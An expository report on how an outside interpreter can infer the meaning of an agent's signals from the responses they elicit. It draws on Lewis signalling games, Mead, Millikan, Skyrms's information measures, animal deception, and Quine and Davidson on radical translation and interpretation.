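# Learning what an AI agent's signals mean from the responses they elicit

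## What the question is, and the signalling game used to study it

Animals, people and artificial agents influence one another through signals, which are calls, gestures, messages and other acts that have their effect mainly because somebody perceives them. An observer who does not know the code behind a set of signals may still want to learn what they mean. Biologists have this problem with the alarm calls of monkeys, and engineers have it with software agents that learn to coordinate by passing each other symbols, because the symbols start out arbitrary and nobody decides in advance what they will stand for. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) reviews about two decades of simulations in which such agents settle on a shared vocabulary without a central authority. An obvious place to look for the meaning of an unknown symbol is in what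 the agent that receives it does next. The question is how much those reactions can reveal, and on what assumptions.

This report uses an example from Staudacher (2010), *Use theories of meaning between conventions and social norms*. Suske hears the forecast for the coming day and holds up either a green card or a red one. Wiske, who has not heard the forecast, sees the card and leaves the house the next day with either a raincoat or sunglasses. We can add a stranger across the street who can see the cards and can see Wiske leave, but who has never come across this use of cards. The question is what the green card meant.

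Suske is the *sender*, the agent whose signals the stranger wants to understand. Wiske is the *responder*, which much of the literature calls the "receiver" or "listener". The coming weather is the *state*, the fact about the world that the sender observes and the signal may report. The rule that links states to signals, say green for rain and red for sun, is the *code*. The stranger is an *outside interpreter*, someone who does not share the code and tries to learn what the signals mean.

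### Lewis's game

The standard model of such cases comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells, is from the American Revolution. A sexton in Boston could see whether the British troops were staying home, setting out by land or setting out by sea. He hung zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry to match, and Paul Revere went home or raised the corresponding alarm. Lewis remarked that he had described all this "without mentioning the meaning of the signals" and had left out nothing important, so the meanings must somehow follow from who did what, and when. This is encouraging for an outside interpreter, who has little else to go on. But the lanterns are an easy case in one respect because, as Staudacher points out, the two men had set up their code beforehand in a language they already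 shared.

In the general signalling game, the players start with no shared language, so no signal is tied to any state. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2018) breaks a round into four steps. The sender observes a state that the responder cannot see, then picks a signal. The responder sees the signal and picks an act. Both then receive a payoff that depends on the state and the act. The players need not know that they are in a game of communication.

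The smallest interesting version has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. In the weather case, the states are rain and sun, and both players get 1 if Wiske's outfit suits the weather and 0 if it does not. The colour of the card does not affect the payoff. A strategy for Suske assigns a card to each kind of weather, and a strategy for Wiske assigns an outfit to each card, so each player has four strategies. The table shows each player's average payoff per round under the sixteen combinations.

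| | Raincoat on green, sunglasses on red | Sunglasses on green, raincoat on red | Always raincoat | Always sunglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green in rain, red in sun | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Red in rain, green in sun | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always green | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always red | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The two combinations that have a payoff of 1 are what Lewis called *signalling systems*, pairs of strategies under which every state leads to the right act. Both are strict Nash equilibria, meaning that a player who changes strategy alone does worse. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) note in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* that the game has no other strict equilibria.

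Swapping the two cards throughout, or *relabelling*, turns one signalling system into the other without changing the weather, the outfits or the payoffs. This is why Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, calls the meaning of such signals purely conventional. It depends on which equilibrium the players happen to have reached. An interpreter who knew everything about the climate and Wiske's wardrobe would still need to see how this particular pair behaves to tell whether green means rain or sun.

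The game has worse equilibria too. Suppose Suske shows green whatever the forecast and Wiske takes her raincoat whatever the card. Each earns ½. Wiske cannot do better because the card carries no information, and Suske cannot do better because Wiske ignores the card. This is a *pooling equilibrium*, one in which the sender sends the same signal in every state. The table contains four of them, one for each pairing of an "always" row with an "always" column. The stranger across the street sees a perfect regularity, a green card and then a raincoat every day, although the card means nothing. The stranger could notice that the red card never appears, but even that clue is missing in populations Skyrms describes, where some senders always use one signal, others always use the other, and every responder ignores both.

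An interpreter has little reason to worry about pooling in practice when the states are equally likely. Skyrms reports that under the replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies spread when they earn more than the average, almost every starting population ends up in a signalling system. Argiento and others proved in 2009 that simple trial-and-error learners get there as well, and Hu and colleagues extend the proof to larger games. Pooling is a greater concern when one state is much more common than the other. If it rains nine days in ten, wearing a raincoat every day is nearly always right, so a code can add little. In such cases, a substantial share of starting populations can end up pooling. Whether an interpreter can assume there is a code to find therefore depends partly on how common each state is in the agents' world.

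Zubek and colleagues treat Lewis's game as the starting point for most later models of emerging communication, and its simplicity is a large part of its appeal. That simplicity also makes signals easier to interpret than they usually are in ordinary talk. The rules set exactly one right act for each state, and both players want that act, so an observer can infer the state from the response. In ordinary talk, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people usually need not agree on what anyone should do given some fact, and the most natural reaction to an assertion is to believe it. An observer can't see that belief directly.

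### What "meaning" may name

In the signalling system where green goes with rain, Staudacher finds two obvious meanings for the green card. It can mean that it is going to rain, which is the state reported, or that Wiske is to take a raincoat, which is the act called for. *A model of interaction semantics* (2020) sets out Lewis's labels for this difference. An indicative signal, or "signal-that", relates mainly to the sender's state, an imperative signal, or "signal-to", relates mainly to the responder's act, and a neutral signal does both. In *Convention*, Lewis distinguished indicative from imperative signals by whose plan is discretionary. The card is indicative if Suske just passes on the forecast and Wiske has to work out what to do about it, and imperative if Suske works that out and Wiske just complies.

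Statistics will not separate the two readings in a working signalling system. A common measure of what a signal says about a state is the logarithm, to base 2, of the state's probability given the signal divided by its probability beforehand. Green raises the probability of rain from ½ to 1, which comes to log₂ 2, or one bit. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, does the sum for acts as well as states, and the figures are identical, because green also raises the probability of the raincoat from ½ to 1. (Readers who go on to this literature should watch the vocabulary. Zubek and colleagues call the state reading "descriptive" and the act reading "indicative", which is Lewis's word for the other one.)

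The readings differ when the system is imperfect. If Wiske starts wearing her raincoat every day while Suske keeps showing green for rain, the card still indicates the weather but is no longer an instruction. If Suske starts showing green for hail as well, the state the card indicates becomes "rain or hail", but the act stays the same.

People also use "meaning" for what the sender intended. Suppose that on a fine morning Suske shows green because he wants to borrow the raincoat in the afternoon. Under the code, green means that it is raining, which is false. It also calls for a raincoat, which Wiske brings. Suske intended to get the coat by making her think it was raining. The same card therefore has a different meaning in each of the three senses. A stranger who saw only the card and the coat would correctly conclude that green calls for a raincoat, but would wrongly think it was raining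 and would not know about Suske's plan.

Shea and colleagues analyse a formal model of mating in which a costly display advertises a male's quality. High-quality males always display, low-quality males display one time in three, and females accept half of the males that display. At this equilibrium, a displaying male is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Accepting him benefits the female only if he is of high quality, while a low-quality male benefits only if she accepts him. The display means "even odds" if its meaning is taken from how often each type of male gives it, but "high quality" if its meaning is taken from the condition under which the female's response benefits her. Neither meaning describes how the low-quality male benefits, and the model does not require him to intend anything.

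Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and the monkeys that hear a call take evasive action. Staudacher argues that the call is better understood as indicating the predator than as an instruction, because how the monkeys escape depends on where they are, while the predator stays the same. That seems right, but an account of how the calls evolved through their effects on relatives does not settle whether a vervet means anything by calling. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* addresses this gap. *Different Approaches to Meaning in Primate Gestural and Vocal Communication* reports that some primatologists use "message" for what the signaller puts in and "meaning" for what the recipient gets out. An interpreter who works from responses starts with what the recipient gets out, and needs a further argument to infer what the signaller puts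 in.

### What an interpreter can see

How hard the task is depends a great deal on what the stranger can observe. In the weather case, this might include any of the following.

- The signals. With rain and sun equally likely, a complete list of the cards shown gives no hint of which colour goes with which weather.
- The responses, here Wiske's choice of outfit. For the stranger this is what biologists call an inadvertent cue: it carries information, though Wiske does not dress in order to inform the street.
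- The states. A stranger who hears the same forecast as Suske can pair it with the cards and read off his half of the code without ever looking at Wiske.
- The payoffs. Whether Wiske comes home dry and content shows whether the exchange worked.
- The sender's next move. If Suske keeps waving the green card until Wiske picks up the raincoat, and then stops, the raincoat was probably what he was after. Students of ape gestures rely on this kind of evidence, as *Assessing flexibility in meaning and context in non‐human communication* explains.
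- The agent's internals. With a trained software agent, an interpreter may be able to inspect the computation that produced the message. Suske's head is harder to open.

When the interpreter can observe the states directly, responses are useful mainly as a check. This report concerns cases where the sender knows things the interpreter does not, and the sender's internals are closed or unreadable. The interpreter's main evidence is then that the sender sent a signal and someone acted afterwards.

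It also matters whether the interpreter only watches or takes part. Some animals, for example, eavesdrop on the alarm calls of other species without taking part. An interpreter that only watches sees correlations, which can mislead. Perhaps Wiske took the raincoat because she saw the clouds herself, and the card and the coat go together only because the weather causes both. A stranger who could hold up a green card on a cloudless day would see whether she still takes the raincoat.

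Researchers on primate calls do much the same when they play a recorded call to animals and watch the reaction. *Different Approaches to Meaning in Primate Gestural and Vocal Communication* notes that no similar experiment is possible for gestures between apes, so gesture researchers focus on the signaller and whether it gestures intentionally. An interpreter can also act as the responder and see what the sender does after a wrong response. In either role, the interpreter becomes part of the system. The learners that Hu and colleagues study become more likely to repeat whatever was just rewarded, so an interpreter who keeps showing cards to such a learner, and lets the results be rewarded or not, may change the code he set out to discover.

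### The circularity

Suppose the stranger sees a green card and then a raincoat, and concludes that green means rain. He is assuming that Wiske wants to stay dry, thinks a raincoat will keep her dry, believed the card and took it the way Suske meant it. Without the last assumption, the same observation also fits the opposite code, since in one of the two combinations that pay 0, Suske shows green for sun and Wiske misreads him and puts on her raincoat. Shea and colleagues point out that signals carry just as much information about the state in a pair that always gets it wrong as in a pair that always gets it right. The stranger could make progress by finding out what Wiske wants, believes and has understood. But the usual way to do that is to ask her or listen to what she tells other people, which only helps someone who already knows what her signals mean. Philosophers have long known a general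 form of this problem as the circle of belief and meaning.

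## Theories that define a signal's meaning by the response to it

The circle would not arise if a signal's meaning were simply the response to it. The stranger would not have to infer Wiske's wishes and beliefs from her raincoat, because that response would itself be the meaning. Several theories start near this idea, but each adds something to the bare response, and what it adds determines how much a stranger could learn by watching.

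### Mead's dog-fight

George Herbert Mead, an American philosopher who taught social psychology at Chicago, came closest to equating a signal's meaning with the response to it. His best-known book, *Mind Self and Society*, appeared in 1934, after his death. His former student Charles Morris compiled it from a stenographer's record of Mead's lectures, students' notes and unpublished manuscripts.

Mead's standard example is a dog-fight. One dog gets ready to attack, the other sees this and shifts its stance, the first changes its approach in response, and so on. Mead called this a conversation of gestures, where a *gesture* is the opening phase of one animal's act, to which another animal adjusts. He did not think either dog means to tell the other anything. He noted that boxers and fencers mostly have to react in the same way because they have no time to think.

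For Mead, the meaning of a gesture lies in the relation among the gesture, the other animal's response, and the outcome of the act that the gesture begins. When a hen clucks and a chick comes and finds food, the cluck refers to food because the chick responds to it as a sign of food. The animals don't have to be aware of a meaning. Mead's wording is sometimes stronger. According to *Mind Self and Society*, one organism's response to another's gesture "is the meaning of that gesture", much as a parry in fencing interprets the thrust.

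A stranger can observe the gesture, the response and the outcome. But this account relies heavily on the outcome, which does not always occur. A successful parry, for example, prevents the hit. An onlooker who knows nothing about fencing sees one blade knock another aside, and he has to learn what parries are for before he can treat this one as evidence of an attack. The same problem arises when a chick runs from danger and escapes.

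A gesture can also mean different things to its sender and its receiver. When a big dog attacks a little one, the little dog puts its tail between its legs and runs, so the attack does not produce in the little dog what it expressed in the big one. Mead held that at this stage "the other person's gesture means what you are going to do about it". The little dog's flight shows what the attack means to the little dog. An interpreter who wants to know the sender's meaning needs some reason to think the two meanings are the same.

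Mead thought that they do coincide in the *significant symbol*, a gesture that calls out in its maker, at least as a tendency, the same response that it calls out in others. If a man shakes his fist in your face, you assume that he has an attack in mind, and the gesture gives you that idea too. Speech is especially suited to this because speakers hear their own words much as their listeners do. *A Behavioristic Account of the Significant Symbol* (Mead, 1922) contrasts such cases with a hen whose pecking shows her chicks a worm and a lost lamb whose bleating shows its mother where it is. Mead wrote that these gestures are not significant to the animals that make them, although an intelligent observer can treat them as significant symbols. The significance may therefore come from the observer.

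### Morris's objection and a reply to it

To have the other's response in oneself, one must be able to take the other's role. Morris, who later edited Mead's book, asked in 1927 how anyone does that. Raduly sets out Morris's argument in *The Scope of Mind in Nature*. To imagine another person's attitude, I must let a present experience stand for one I once had and now ascribe to that person. But an experience that stands for another experience is already a symbol. Role-taking therefore needs symbols, while Mead uses role-taking to explain how symbols arise.

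Morris's own solution was a simpler kind of symbol that involves nobody else. A cat sees a mouse disappear into a hole, and afterwards the hole brings the mouse to mind. His evidence was an experiment that the psychologist Walter Hunter published in 1913. Hunter taught rats, raccoons, dogs and children that a lit door led to a reward. He then switched the light off before they reached the door, and in later trials before they set out. Morris granted that after a short delay an animal might succeed just by keeping its body pointed the right way. After a longer one, he argued, it must be using a memory of the light, since a habit of going to doors for food would not be enough to pick the right one. The experiment is good evidence that animals retain something about an absent stimulus, but whether that trace is a symbol depends on accepting Morris's definition.

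Another of Morris's criticisms matters more to the stranger. He thought that behaviourists, who explained thought through stimulus and response, confused a stimulus that can replace another with one that stands for it. Smoke may set off the same reaction as fire, but that alone does not make smoke a symbol of fire. Likewise, Wiske takes the same raincoat when she sees a green card as when she sees a dark sky, but her taking it does not show what the card was about.

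*G.H. Mead* (Gillespie, 2005) defends Mead against the charge of circularity. On this reading, people can take another's role because they have been in that role before, in reality or in play. A child kicks a ball at a wall as a striker would, then lunges for the rebound as a goalkeeper would. Later, the child can respond to itself as it once responded to others. It acquires that response by having been in the other position, and needs no symbol to do so. Games then help to join the two attitudes, because players swap positions, the same rules apply to everyone, and a shout of "pass" sounds the same to the player who wants the ball and the player who has it.

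Gillespie thinks reactions from others would not be enough. Rewards can train a dog to point at food without making it aware of what pointing means. He does break the circle at one point, because he explains where the other's attitude comes from without assuming symbols. But he doubts that the mechanisms he finds in Mead fully explain how the two attitudes come together.

This defence makes the stranger's position harder. Gillespie (2012), in *Position exchange*, adds that people extend a more or less similar experience of their own to another person, rather than taking over that person's actual experience. A stranger who has dressed according to someone else's forecast can extend that experience to Wiske. An interpreter with no similar experience would see the same cards and coats but have much less basis for interpreting them.

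### What the responder needs to be the case

The philosopher Ruth Millikan, in work published from 1984 onward, also explains a signal's content through those who use it, whom she calls its *consumers*. She asks what has to be the case for their response to do its job. Her account rests on the idea of a *proper function*, which *Gesture, meaning, and intentionality* (Baggio, 2023) summarises. A thing's proper function is what it is supposed to do because of a history of natural selection or learning, as a heart is supposed to pump blood.

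Wiske responds to the green card by taking a raincoat. That response has persisted because it kept her dry, which it could do only on days when it rained. The reasoning starts from her response, but it takes the card's content to be the condition under which that response helps, so green means rain.

This allows for error in a way that a list of present responses cannot, because a signal can be supposed to match the world and still fail to match it. Baggio quotes an old puzzle about whether frogs see flies or black dots. A frog may snap at any small dark thing that moves, whether or not it is a fly, so its behaviour alone suggests the meaning "small dark thing". But snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when the thing was edible, and that is what matters on Millikan's approach. Baggio describes this as a contrast between what organisms are supposed to do and what they are merely disposed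 to do.

A stranger who arrives today can see only how people are now disposed to respond to a signal. Two populations could respond in the same way and the signal could still differ in content between them, because different benefits had kept the practice going. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett, 2019) describes Godfrey-Smith's proposal to look at why a signal stays in use rather than why it first evolved, since signals change their meaning over time, in human cultures within a few generations. The stranger could then, in principle, find out why a signal stays in use by intervening. If Wiske stopped consulting the cards once she had moved to a house with a covered walk to work, she had probably been using them to stay dry. The stranger would still have to learn what the response does for her, which in practice is close to learning what she wants.

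### Skyrms's measure of content

Brian Skyrms leaves out purpose and history. On his account, a signal's content about the world is the way it changes the probabilities of the possible states. For each state the change is the log ratio already worked out for the green card,

log₂ [ P(state given signal) / P(state) ],

and the content is the whole list of these numbers. The amount of information in the signal is their average, weighted by the probabilities after the signal. A second list does the same for the responder's acts.

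For the two-state game, the table compares a perfect code with one in which Suske shows the wrong card one day in five, whatever the weather. Wiske obeys the card in both cases.

| After a green card | Perfect code | Suske wrong one day in five |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | log₂(1/0.5) = 1 | log₂(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.68 |
| Sun | log₂(0/0.5) = −∞ | log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ −1.32 |
| Average for states | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
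| Raincoat | log₂(1/0.5) = 1 | log₂(1/0.5) = 1 |
| Sunglasses | log₂(0/0.5) = −∞ | log₂(0/0.5) = −∞ |
| Average for acts | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An entry of minus infinity means that the signal rules something out. Suske's mistakes remove almost three quarters of the card's information about the weather but none about the raincoat. A stranger who sees only cards and clothes can work out the rows for acts, which are identical for the two codes. If he uses them to judge the weather, he will trust Suske far too much.

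Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, explains that such a list can be expressed as a clause beginning with "that" when the signal rules out at least one state. Green therefore has the content that it will rain under the perfect code, but has only the numbers under the unreliable code, where it rules out nothing. This conflicts with the usual view that an unreliable forecaster who predicts rain has still predicted rain. Skyrms and Barrett deal with this, for players with common interests, by taking the content from the equilibrium that the players' behaviour approximates, so that occasional mistakes do not change it.

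Godfrey-Smith also objects to measuring a signal's content by how much it changes probabilities. A responder needs to know how likely each state of the world is, and knowing how much the signal changed that probability doesn't help it further. Suppose Wiske lives in a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, and a green card raises the chance of rain to one in ten. The entry for rain is log₂ 10, or about 3.3, far higher than anything in the table. But sunglasses are still the right choice on nine out of ten days with a green card, so she does best to wear them whichever card she sees.

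He suggests using the list of probabilities after the signal instead. A signal's distance from the truth on a given day is then minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual state. With the unreliable code, a green card is 0.32 bits from the truth when it rains and 2.32 bits from it when the sun shines. Godfrey-Smith doubts that we must choose one list as *the* content, since a signal is related to the world in several ways and different ones matter for different purposes.

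### Reports and commands

He is less willing to accept the list for acts. He argues that telling a responder how the probabilities of its own acts have changed would be pointless, and that in simple systems it is more natural to treat this side of the content as an instruction to do something. Millikan holds that simple signs are both reports and commands, and calls them "pushmi-pullyu" signs after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The green card in the perfect code fits this description well because it goes with exactly one state and one act.

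A signal favours one reading when states and acts do not match one to one. Suppose that rain, hail and sun are equally likely, that a raincoat is right for both rain and hail, and that Suske shows green for both. Green then raises the probabilities of rain and of hail from ⅓ to ½, and that of the raincoat from ⅔ to 1. It carries an average of 0.58 bits about states and the same about acts, but it leaves two states possible and only one act, which favours the reading "take your raincoat". The vervets' leopard call leans towards a reading about the state, because it goes with one predator but many escapes.

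However, one could also count rain and hail as a single state, wet weather, and then green is a good report again. A change in circumstances would better distinguish a report from a command. Suppose the raincoat is useless in hail and Wiske ought to stay at home. If Suske still shows green for hail, he is reporting the weather, but if he stops, green was a command. Without such a change, a stranger has little basis for preferring one reading. Engineers who translate the messages of trained agents similarly choose whether to match messages by the beliefs or the acts they induce.

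### Misunderstood, ignored and deceptive signals

Suppose that Suske always shows green for rain, and that Wiske always takes green to mean sun and goes out in sunglasses. Skyrms (2008) points out in *Signals*, a draft of his book on the subject, that the signal carries the maximum amount of information about both states and acts. The amount of information therefore does not reveal the mistake. A stranger who equated the meaning with the response would conclude that green means sun.

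Mead's account of the dog-fight gives no grounds for calling Wiske mistaken, because her response fixes the card's meaning for her. His concept of the significant symbol does allow for a mismatch. When Suske holds up the green card, he would himself tend to reach for a raincoat, and Wiske does not. But then the card is not a significant symbol between them, and it is unclear why his tendency should count as the correct one. Paul Grice, who located meaning in the sender's intentions, would answer that Suske's intention settles this, but the stranger cannot observe that intention.

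Skyrms offers a test that does not mention intentions. When the two players have the same interests, the sender has passed on perfect information if the responder acts as she would have acted had she seen the state herself. The stranger could apply this test by comparing what Wiske takes on mornings when she can presumably see the rain through the window with what she takes after a green card. If she takes a raincoat on the rainy mornings but sunglasses after a green card, she may have misread the card, or the card may have accurately forecast sun. To tell which, he also needs to know the weather on the green-card days.

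For Millikan, the answer depends on whether the code has worked in the past. If it has worked for years and Wiske makes a mistake today, green still means rain. If she has got it wrong from the start, the practice has never kept her dry, so green has no history of success that could have given it a content.

An ignored signal is a worse problem for a stranger. Suppose that Suske's cards are always accurate and Wiske wears a raincoat every day. The green card carries one bit about the weather, but its entry for the raincoat is log₂(1/1), which is zero. If a signal's meaning is the response to it, the green card has no meaning, even though anyone who knew the code could tell the weather from it.

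Wiske may be ignoring the cards because they carry no information, as in a pooling equilibrium. She may also be ignoring informative cards, either for a good reason, as in the desert, or out of stubbornness, and her clothes look the same in all three cases.

A signal that usually works may go unanswered once. If a lost lamb bleats and the ewe does not come, it would be odd to say that the bleat meant nothing. On Millikan's approach it still has meaning, because it belongs to a practice that past responses have kept going. Mead can say the same only by tying meaning to the usual response rather than to the response on that occasion, and the interpreter then has to decide which occasions are usual.

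Deception makes that decision difficult. Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* fly towards the flashes of receptive females. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, produce the same flashes and eat the males that come. The males respond to both in the same way. Mead's third element, the outcome, distinguishes the two cases, and he discussed the boxer who feints to create an opening. But we can't call the predator's flash a feint without first assuming that the flash indicates mating rather than predation.

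A statistical account also has trouble explaining how a signal can be false. Skyrms and Barrett observe that if the content of the flash is whatever goes with it, the flash means "receptive female or hungry predator" and is never false. Defining the content as whatever most often goes with the signal does not help either, because in some species most alarm calls are false.

In Skyrms's book, a signal carries misinformation if it raises the probability of a state that is not actual or lowers the probability of the actual one. Misinformation is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits from it at the responder's expense. One of his examples, which Godfrey-Smith examines, has three equally likely states. The sender uses one message in states 1 and 2 and another in state 3. The responder answers the first message with a compromise act that gives the sender a payoff of 10 and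 the responder 8. If she knew whether the state was 1 or 2, she would choose an act that gives the sender 2 and herself 10. In state 1, the first message raises the probability of state 2 from ⅓ to ½, so Skyrms counts it as deceptive.

Godfrey-Smith disagrees, and he seems to be right. The message amounts to "state 1 or state 2", which is true, and telling less than one knows is not deceiving. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez points out that Skyrms's definition also counts some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. Godfrey-Smith would instead separate the uses of a signal that sustain the practice from those that would undermine it if they became more common. A male vervet that gives a false alarm to hold off a rival is exploiting a call that other uses sustain. The three-state example has no such difference, because all uses of the first message sustain the practice equally.

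Skyrms and Barrett reach a similar conclusion by taking a signal's content only from contexts in which sender and responder have a common interest. For the fireflies, these are the encounters with a receptive *Photinus* female, so the flash means that such a female is present, and the predator's flash is false. The benefit-based method of Shea and colleagues gives the same result because it keeps only the cases that benefit both sides. Senders benefit from the flash both when a *Photinus* is ready to mate and when a *Photuris* is ready to eat, but males benefit only in the first case.

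These proposals allow false signals to have a meaning, but applying them takes more than a record of responses. Capuchin monkeys sometimes give alarm calls near food when there is no predator. In the study that Skyrms and Barrett describe, nearby dominant monkeys fled from these calls about 40 percent of the time, and the caller then often got the banana. To classify such a call as a false report of a predator, the interpreter has to know that both monkeys want to avoid predators and get the banana. A biologist can be fairly sure of this before hearing any calls. The stranger in the street knows much less about what Suske and Wiske want, which is part of what he hoped to learn from the cards.

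## Philosophical accounts of interpreting a speaker from scratch

The biologist in the last example starts with a good idea of what monkeys want. Philosophers have mostly worked on the harder case, in which the interpreter begins with no particular knowledge of the speaker's words, beliefs or wants. The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine gave the best-known version. *Word and Object* (Quine, 1960) describes a linguist who arrives among a people whom no outsider has met, with no interpreter and no related language to help. The linguist can observe only what is going on around the speakers and what they do, including the sounds they make. Quine called the task *radical translation*. He did not think that anyone faces it in this pure form, since one can usually find people who know a little of both languages.

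### Quine's field linguist

A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and a linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a tentative translation. The linguist cannot test this guess well by just waiting for more remarks. Suppose that three of the native sentences mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". People make one remark at a time, so the linguist hears each sentence in a different set of situations and never learns that the speaker would also have accepted "Animal" every time he said "Rabbit". The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in one situation after another and note whether the speaker agrees, disagrees or does neither, although asking may influence the answer.

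The speaker's responses are also signals that the linguist has to interpret. Gestures are an unreliable guide to yes and no, because a Turk's are nearly the reverse of an English speaker's. Suppose the two usual answers are "Evet" and "Yok". Quine's linguist repeats the speaker's remarks to see which answer he gets. He also answers the speaker's remarks with each word, expecting "yes" to be received more calmly. Quine conceded that neither test is conclusive, but they give the linguist a working hypothesis, which he can drop if everything afterwards goes badly.

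Both tests rely on the assumptions that the speaker agrees with what he has just said and doesn't like contradiction. If the linguist mixed up the speaker's words for "yes" and "no", rabbits would seem to prompt a "no" to "Gavagai?", and the linguist would conclude that the sentence means there is no rabbit about. But the speaker volunteers this sentence just as a rabbit runs past, so on this translation he would be saying something plainly false. The linguist can reject the translation only by assuming, before he has translated a single word, that people don't routinely say plainly false things.

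An answer is also useless if the scene did not cause it. If the question means "Is somebody away tracking a giraffe?", the speaker may say yes all day, whatever is in front of him. Quine therefore has the linguist ask, show the speaker something new, and ask again. If the answer changes, the new thing prompted it. The *affirmative stimulus meaning* of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, is the set of stimulations that could change his answer from no to yes. The negative stimulus meaning is the set that could change it from yes to no, and the two together make up the stimulus meaning. A stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eye, or its equivalent for the other senses. Quine defined stimulus meaning by stimulations rather than by objects such as rabbits because a good fake rabbit would get the same answer as a real one.

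Even if the linguist establishes that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, he still does not know what the word *gavagai* applies to. It might apply to rabbits, to brief stages of rabbits' lives, or to attached parts of rabbits. It might even name the single scattered object that all rabbits make up, or the property of being a rabbit. Whenever one of these is in view, so are the others, and anyone who points at one points at them all.

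The linguist could point at an ear and then a foot and ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A yes would seem to favour whole rabbits over parts. However, the question uses the native expression for "is the same as", which he can only have translated by the same kind of guesswork. If he translates it instead as "belongs to the same animal as", he would expect a yes if *gavagai* means an attached part. Quine concluded that a linguist who settles on whole rabbits assumes the speaker is enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none for their stages or parts.

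Quine generalised this into the *indeterminacy of translation*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes this as the thesis that there are always alternative translations and nothing objective can decide between them. This goes further than the relabelling problem in the signalling game, where the stranger could learn whether green meant rain by watching one pair of players in all weathers. Quine's linguist could not learn whether he was hearing about rabbits or rabbit parts, however long he watched.

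Quine held, though, that the more directly a sentence depends on what is in view, the less its rival translations can differ. The linguist can also identify negation, because it turns sentences people accept into ones they reject. Someone who only wants to know whether a rabbit is nearby, or whether to take a coat, can tolerate much of Quine's indeterminacy. But he does need to tell the speaker's word for rain from the word for sun, and Quine's method keeps him from confusing them only if the speaker's answers reliably follow the weather.

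### Davidson's circle

A speaker's answers depend on beliefs as well as meanings, so the answers can change while the meanings stay the same. In one of Quine's examples, an explorer has learned to call a mountain "Everest" when he sees it from Tibet and a mountain he sees from Nepal "Gaurisanker". At first, no view would make him accept both names. Then he discovers that there is only one mountain, and from that day he accepts both names from either side. He has only learned some geography, but a linguist who goes by stimulus meanings would have to say that the meanings have changed.

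Donald Davidson, an American philosopher who took up Quine's problem, made this the central difficulty in his own version, *radical interpretation*. Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, explains that Davidson wanted to know what it is for words to mean what they do, and thought the best approach was to ask how somebody could come to understand a speaker from scratch. His basic evidence was which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. He thought an interpreter can detect that someone holds a sentence true without knowing what it means or what belief it expresses. This seems a little optimistic given the trouble with "Evet" and "Yok", but the difficulty arises even if we grant it.

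Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, illustrates the problem with a speaker called Karla. Suppose we have found that, other things being equal, Karla holds a certain sentence true when and only when it is raining. She does so because of what she believes about the weather and what she knows the sentence to mean. Our record would be the same whether the sentence means that it is raining and she is right about the weather, or it means that the sun is shining and she is always wrong.

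A little notation shows how general this is. Let *b* take each state of the world to what the speaker then believes, and let *m* take each belief to the sentence that expresses it. The record contains only the combined result, *m*(*b*(state)). Now shuffle the beliefs in any way, and undo the shuffle in the meanings:

*b*′ = π∘*b*, *m*′ = *m*∘π⁻¹, so that *m*′∘*b*′ = *m*∘*b*.

The record fits both pairs equally well. If every state has its own belief and its own sentence, there are *n*! such pairs for *n* states, so there are two for rain and sun and six for the sexton's three lantern signals. This problem did not show up in the signalling game because the model assumes that the sender sees the state correctly.

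Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, which Ludwig divides into two parts. Under the first, which Davidson called correspondence, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about her surroundings. In the notation above, this sets each belief equal to the actual state, so the interpreter can infer the meanings directly from the record. Under the second, coherence, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is largely rational.

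The two can conflict, so you can sometimes conclude that a speaker is mistaken. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* (Ludwig, 2020) gives the example of a man who has so far used "rabbit" as you do, but who says "Lo, a rabbit" on spotting what you can see is a hedgehog. You could decide that his word also covers hedgehogs, but if he can't see the animal's head from where he is standing, it is simpler to suppose that he has made a mistake.

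A single remark also doesn't settle what an expression means. Verheggen notes that "Gavagai" might at first seem to mean that something furry, or something cute, has gone by. The interpreter can narrow this down only by seeing how the expression is used on many other occasions and how it contrasts with other expressions. Davidson wanted the interpreter to end up with a theory modelled on the logician Alfred Tarski's work on truth. A limited set of axioms about words and ways of combining them would give the conditions under which each sentence is true. A wrong guess about one word would then affect the truth conditions assigned to every sentence that contains it. Davidson later doubted that such a theory could cover a whole natural language, though he still thought it could cover large parts of one.

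### What Lewis added

David Lewis replied to Davidson in 1974, five years after he published the signalling game. Lewis's problem is to start from all the facts about a speaker, Karl, as a physical system and work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean (quoted in Chalmers, 2025, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*). Desires are therefore among the unknowns, which suits an interpreter who has to explain a speaker's actions as well as his sentences.

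Lewis used several principles to connect the unknowns to the evidence and to one another. Under his principle of charity, Karl believes and desires what we would in his place, assuming he shares our way of learning from experience and our most basic values. Under his principle of rationalisation, these beliefs and desires must make sense of what Karl does. Two other principles require that Karl generally speak truthfully and that his beliefs be the same whether expressed in his language or ours. In Lewis's preferred procedure, the interpreter first works out Karl's beliefs and desires from his behaviour and history of evidence, then uses them to work out what his words mean.

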